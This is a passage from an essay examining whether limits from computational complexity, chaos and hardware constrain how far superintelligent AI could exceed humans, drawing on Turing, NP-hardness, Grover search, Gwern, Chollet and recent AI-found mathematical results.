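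Cannell predicted that human-level AI would take about as much training compute as GPT-4, which he put at 10^25 FLOPs, and that superintelligence would take far more. His prediction has held up fairly well. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs, and GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26.

AI has progressed partly because developers bought far more chips and partly because they found training methods that need less computing for the same performance. Google's energy per prompt also fell much faster than better chips alone could explain. These software gains would be unlikely if software had already been near its limit, although they took months or years to arrive.

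Cannell's predictions about chips have held up better. He expected the gains from shrinking transistors to run out, leaving a few more from lower precision, and most of the recent improvement has come from using fewer bits per number. Habryka had offered to bet $1,000 that computing per dollar would keep doubling at least every three years for six years. Cannell later noted that the H100's price had risen about as much as its speed, and said he probably should have taken the bet if it covered only the leading chips.

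Cannell's most distinctive prediction was that AI would become "more like the brain, not less". The record so far is mixed. The leading models still run on chips that separate memory from arithmetic, and neuromorphic chips remain niche, though Cannell hadn't expected them to be very useful until ordinary chips stopped improving. Models still need far more text than a child does. But many large models now use only some of their weights for each token, much as most neurons in the brain are quiet at any moment.

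The newest models also reason at length, writing out thousands of steps that each depend on the ones before. A person working through a proof does something similar. But Yudkowsky expected fast machines to exploit such long chains, and a chip can get through them much faster than a brain can.

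## Do limits from mathematics bound intelligence more tightly than physics does?

Mathematics puts some tasks out of reach of every machine, however efficient its hardware. A superintelligence would face these limits just as people do. Some writers conclude that it could never do much better than we can, but that follows only if people are already close to the limits.

### Perfect prediction

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

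Turing's result rules out a perfect predictor. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, is an ideal way to predict the next item in a sequence.

1. Collect every program that would reproduce the data so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^-L, where L is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Let the programs vote on the next item according to their weights.

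After seeing 01010101, the method gives the short program "keep repeating 01" more weight than longer programs that print the same eight digits and then something else. If a program of K bits can generate the data, the method's squared errors add up to at most about 0.35K, even over an endless sequence. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter later extended the idea to an ideal agent called AIXI, which uses this kind of prediction to choose the actions that should bring the most reward.

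Nobody can build either of them, because the first step requires knowing which programs will eventually produce more output and which will run forever without producing any more. A computer could instead run every program up to a certain length for a limited time. But there are 2^300 programs that are 300 bits long, which is only the length of about 37 characters of text.

So a superintelligence couldn't predict perfectly. But Turing's proof applies equally to people and machines, and it doesn't show how far either falls short of the ideal.

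### Too many possibilities

Many other tasks are possible in principle but take far too long. Planning and scheduling often require finding a good combination of yes-or-no choices, and n choices have 2^n combinations. The table shows how many choices different searchers could handle in a year by trying every combination, under the generous assumption that each test takes only one operation. The last two rows use Bremermann's limit, the maximum computing speed for a computer of a given mass.

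| Searcher | Combinations per second | Choices searched in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 24 |
| A 100-megawatt site of Rubin processors | 1.4 × 10^21 | 95 |
| One kilogram at Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10^50 | 191 |
| The whole Earth at Bremermann's limit | 8 × 10^74 | 273 |

Each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Three billion users can form more than 10^2,200 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. Yet checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs.

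NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of those that are also quick to solve. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Finding the group of friends and finding the shortest route through a list of cities (the travelling salesman problem) are both NP-hard.

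Most experts believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no algorithm can quickly solve every case of an NP-hard problem. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, this would apply even to a superintelligence.

Quantum computers would help less than people often suppose. A quantum computer can represent all N combinations at once, but measuring it reveals only one of them, at random. In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to make the right one more likely to appear. Each combination has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of seeing it. The right combination starts with amplitude 1/√N, and each early step adds about 2/√N. After about 0.8√N steps, a measurement will almost certainly reveal it.

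Other researchers proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn about the problem is to test combinations. Since the square root of 2^n is 2^(n/2), a quantum computer as fast as the Rubin site could search the combinations of about 190 choices in a year, rather than 95 choices.

Quantum computers can do much better on some problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes an AI proof that rules out such large speedups for yes-or-no questions about huge collections of random bits.

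### The argument from hardness

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the argument that computational complexity would keep even a very intelligent AI from changing much. According to that argument, most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which have only small consequences.

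The writer Ramez Naam gave a numerical version of this argument, in which he assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could do better simply by copying itself. He also criticizes Naam for assuming that the AI can't get more computing power.

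Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues from the limits of prediction instead. He starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula for how fast intelligence grows, which divides the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of improving it. Growth is exponential if an AI's effort rises with its intelligence while the difficulty stays the same, but it may only be steady if the difficulty rises too.

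Benthall expects an AI to find it increasingly hard to improve its predictions. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and its hardware limits how fast it can calculate. It can't improve its initial assumptions without evidence, except by luck. It can gather better data, but that depends on the outside world.

He accepts that the argument isn't decisive. A ceiling on accuracy matters little to an agent far below it. Exact calculation of this kind is NP-hard in general, so real systems have to use approximations, which they can keep improving. AI researchers also improve a system's initial assumptions by testing which designs learn best. Even steady growth would eventually take an AI far beyond people if nothing stopped it.

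The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence doesn't exist. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, in which he calls our environment, not our brain, the current bottleneck. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, every way of predicting the next toss is right half the time.

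But our world isn't drawn at random from all possible worlds. Aaronson objected that the theorem shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems, which is trivial. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky likewise argued that one human brain can cope with many different environments because those environments share structure.

Chollet's point about the environment is stronger, since even a perfect reasoner has to wait for the results of some experiments. But much of mathematics needs no experiments, and AI has advanced very quickly there.

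### Worst cases and typical cases

Gwern's main reply is that NP-hardness concerns finding exact answers in the worst cases. In practice, researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

The gap between worst and typical cases is just as large for satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true. One program solved a planning problem with more than a million variables, while the Earth-sized computer in the table couldn't try every combination of values for 300. Modern solvers guess a variable's value and work out what follows. When they reach a contradiction, they record which choices caused it and never try that combination again, which can rule out a huge number of possibilities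 at once.

Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely meet a problem they can't solve unless they look for one. Encryption is an important exception, because its designers try to make every case hard. But Gwern notes that spies can often avoid the hard problem by stealing a key or exploiting faulty software.

Approximation has limits too. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is NP-hard to approximate the best answer even slightly better than known methods do. Suppose we want to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. This limit again concerns the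 worst case, and a program may do much better on a typical network.

A commenter on a forum post about Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* objected that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, since sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as the theory suggests. That is fair, but one solver can still be much better than another at a problem that is hard for everyone.

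A small advantage in each round can also decide a long contest. Someone who has a 55 percent chance of winning each round will win a contest of 1,001 rounds about 99.9 percent of the time. In chess, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially for people and programs alike. Yet Gwern calculates from their ratings that the best program of 2016 would win about 94 percent of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

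Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, suggested that people working on computationally hard mathematics need not fear running out of work yet. Gwern pointed out that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines had already mastered both. The same has since happened in mathematics. According to Aaronson, OpenAI released 372 major results in one day in October 2026.

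### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that an initial error e₀ grows by a factor of about 2.72 in each period τ. After a time t, the error is

e₀ × exp(t/τ).

If a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, its range is

T = τ ln(E/e₀).

Measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely divides e₀ by a million, which adds τ ln(10^6), or about 14τ, to the range. A further million-fold improvement adds only another 14τ.

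If errors in the weather doubled every two days, τ would be 2.9 days and the first improvement would add 40 days. Real weather is probably less predictable, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit day-to-day forecasts to a few weeks, however good the measurements. If he was right, even a superintelligence couldn't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year.

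But forecasters hadn't reached the limit. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, as of 6 September, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30 percent better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, but had only matched them on storms' strength.

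An agent can also act on a system it can't predict. Nobody can say which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will fall, but many people can keep it upright with small corrections. Gwern cites a remark, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

### What AI has found in algorithms

Algorithms are another test of how much room for improvement people had left. A factory deciding how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials can often use linear programming. The constraints define a many-sided solid, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it finds that plan.

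Nobody has seen the simplex method be slow in practice, according to Sophie Huiberts, who studies such methods, in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025). But common versions can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems. Since 1979, researchers have known other methods that are quick in every case, but they may need more arithmetic steps when the numbers have more digits. For decades people sought a strongly polynomial algorithm, which would be quick in every case without the number of steps depending on the digits. AI found one, and OpenAI released it on 24 November 2026.

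On the same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a reasonably short path of edges always joins any two corners of such a solid (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*). A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't be quick in every case. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect. The smallest counterexample may have 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real software can shift the constraints slightly, which she and her colleagues had already shown makes the method quick.

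*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists many other results. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. People had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and AI lowered it to at most 2.25. It can't fall below 2, because the answer has n² entries. AI made less progress on the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. For a list of n numbers, the number of steps fell from about 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.49n), which only halves the work when n is 100.

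Some supposed limits were wrong. Many researchers had assumed that the worst-case time to solve satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, even when each clause has only three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how AI disproved this in October 2026 by finding an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm still tries every combination of values unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

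AI has also proved new limits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's proof that no quick method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent, a quantity that combines the entries of a square table of numbers. The proof doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of a practical size. One of his readers replied that AI may soon be able to do centuries of mathematical research in months.

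Whether P equals NP may matter less to AI's abilities than the question's fame suggests. If they are equal, the algorithm for solving NP problems could still be too slow to use, and if they differ, programs can still solve most of the cases people care about. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of examples of things people could do only with a quick method for every problem in NP.
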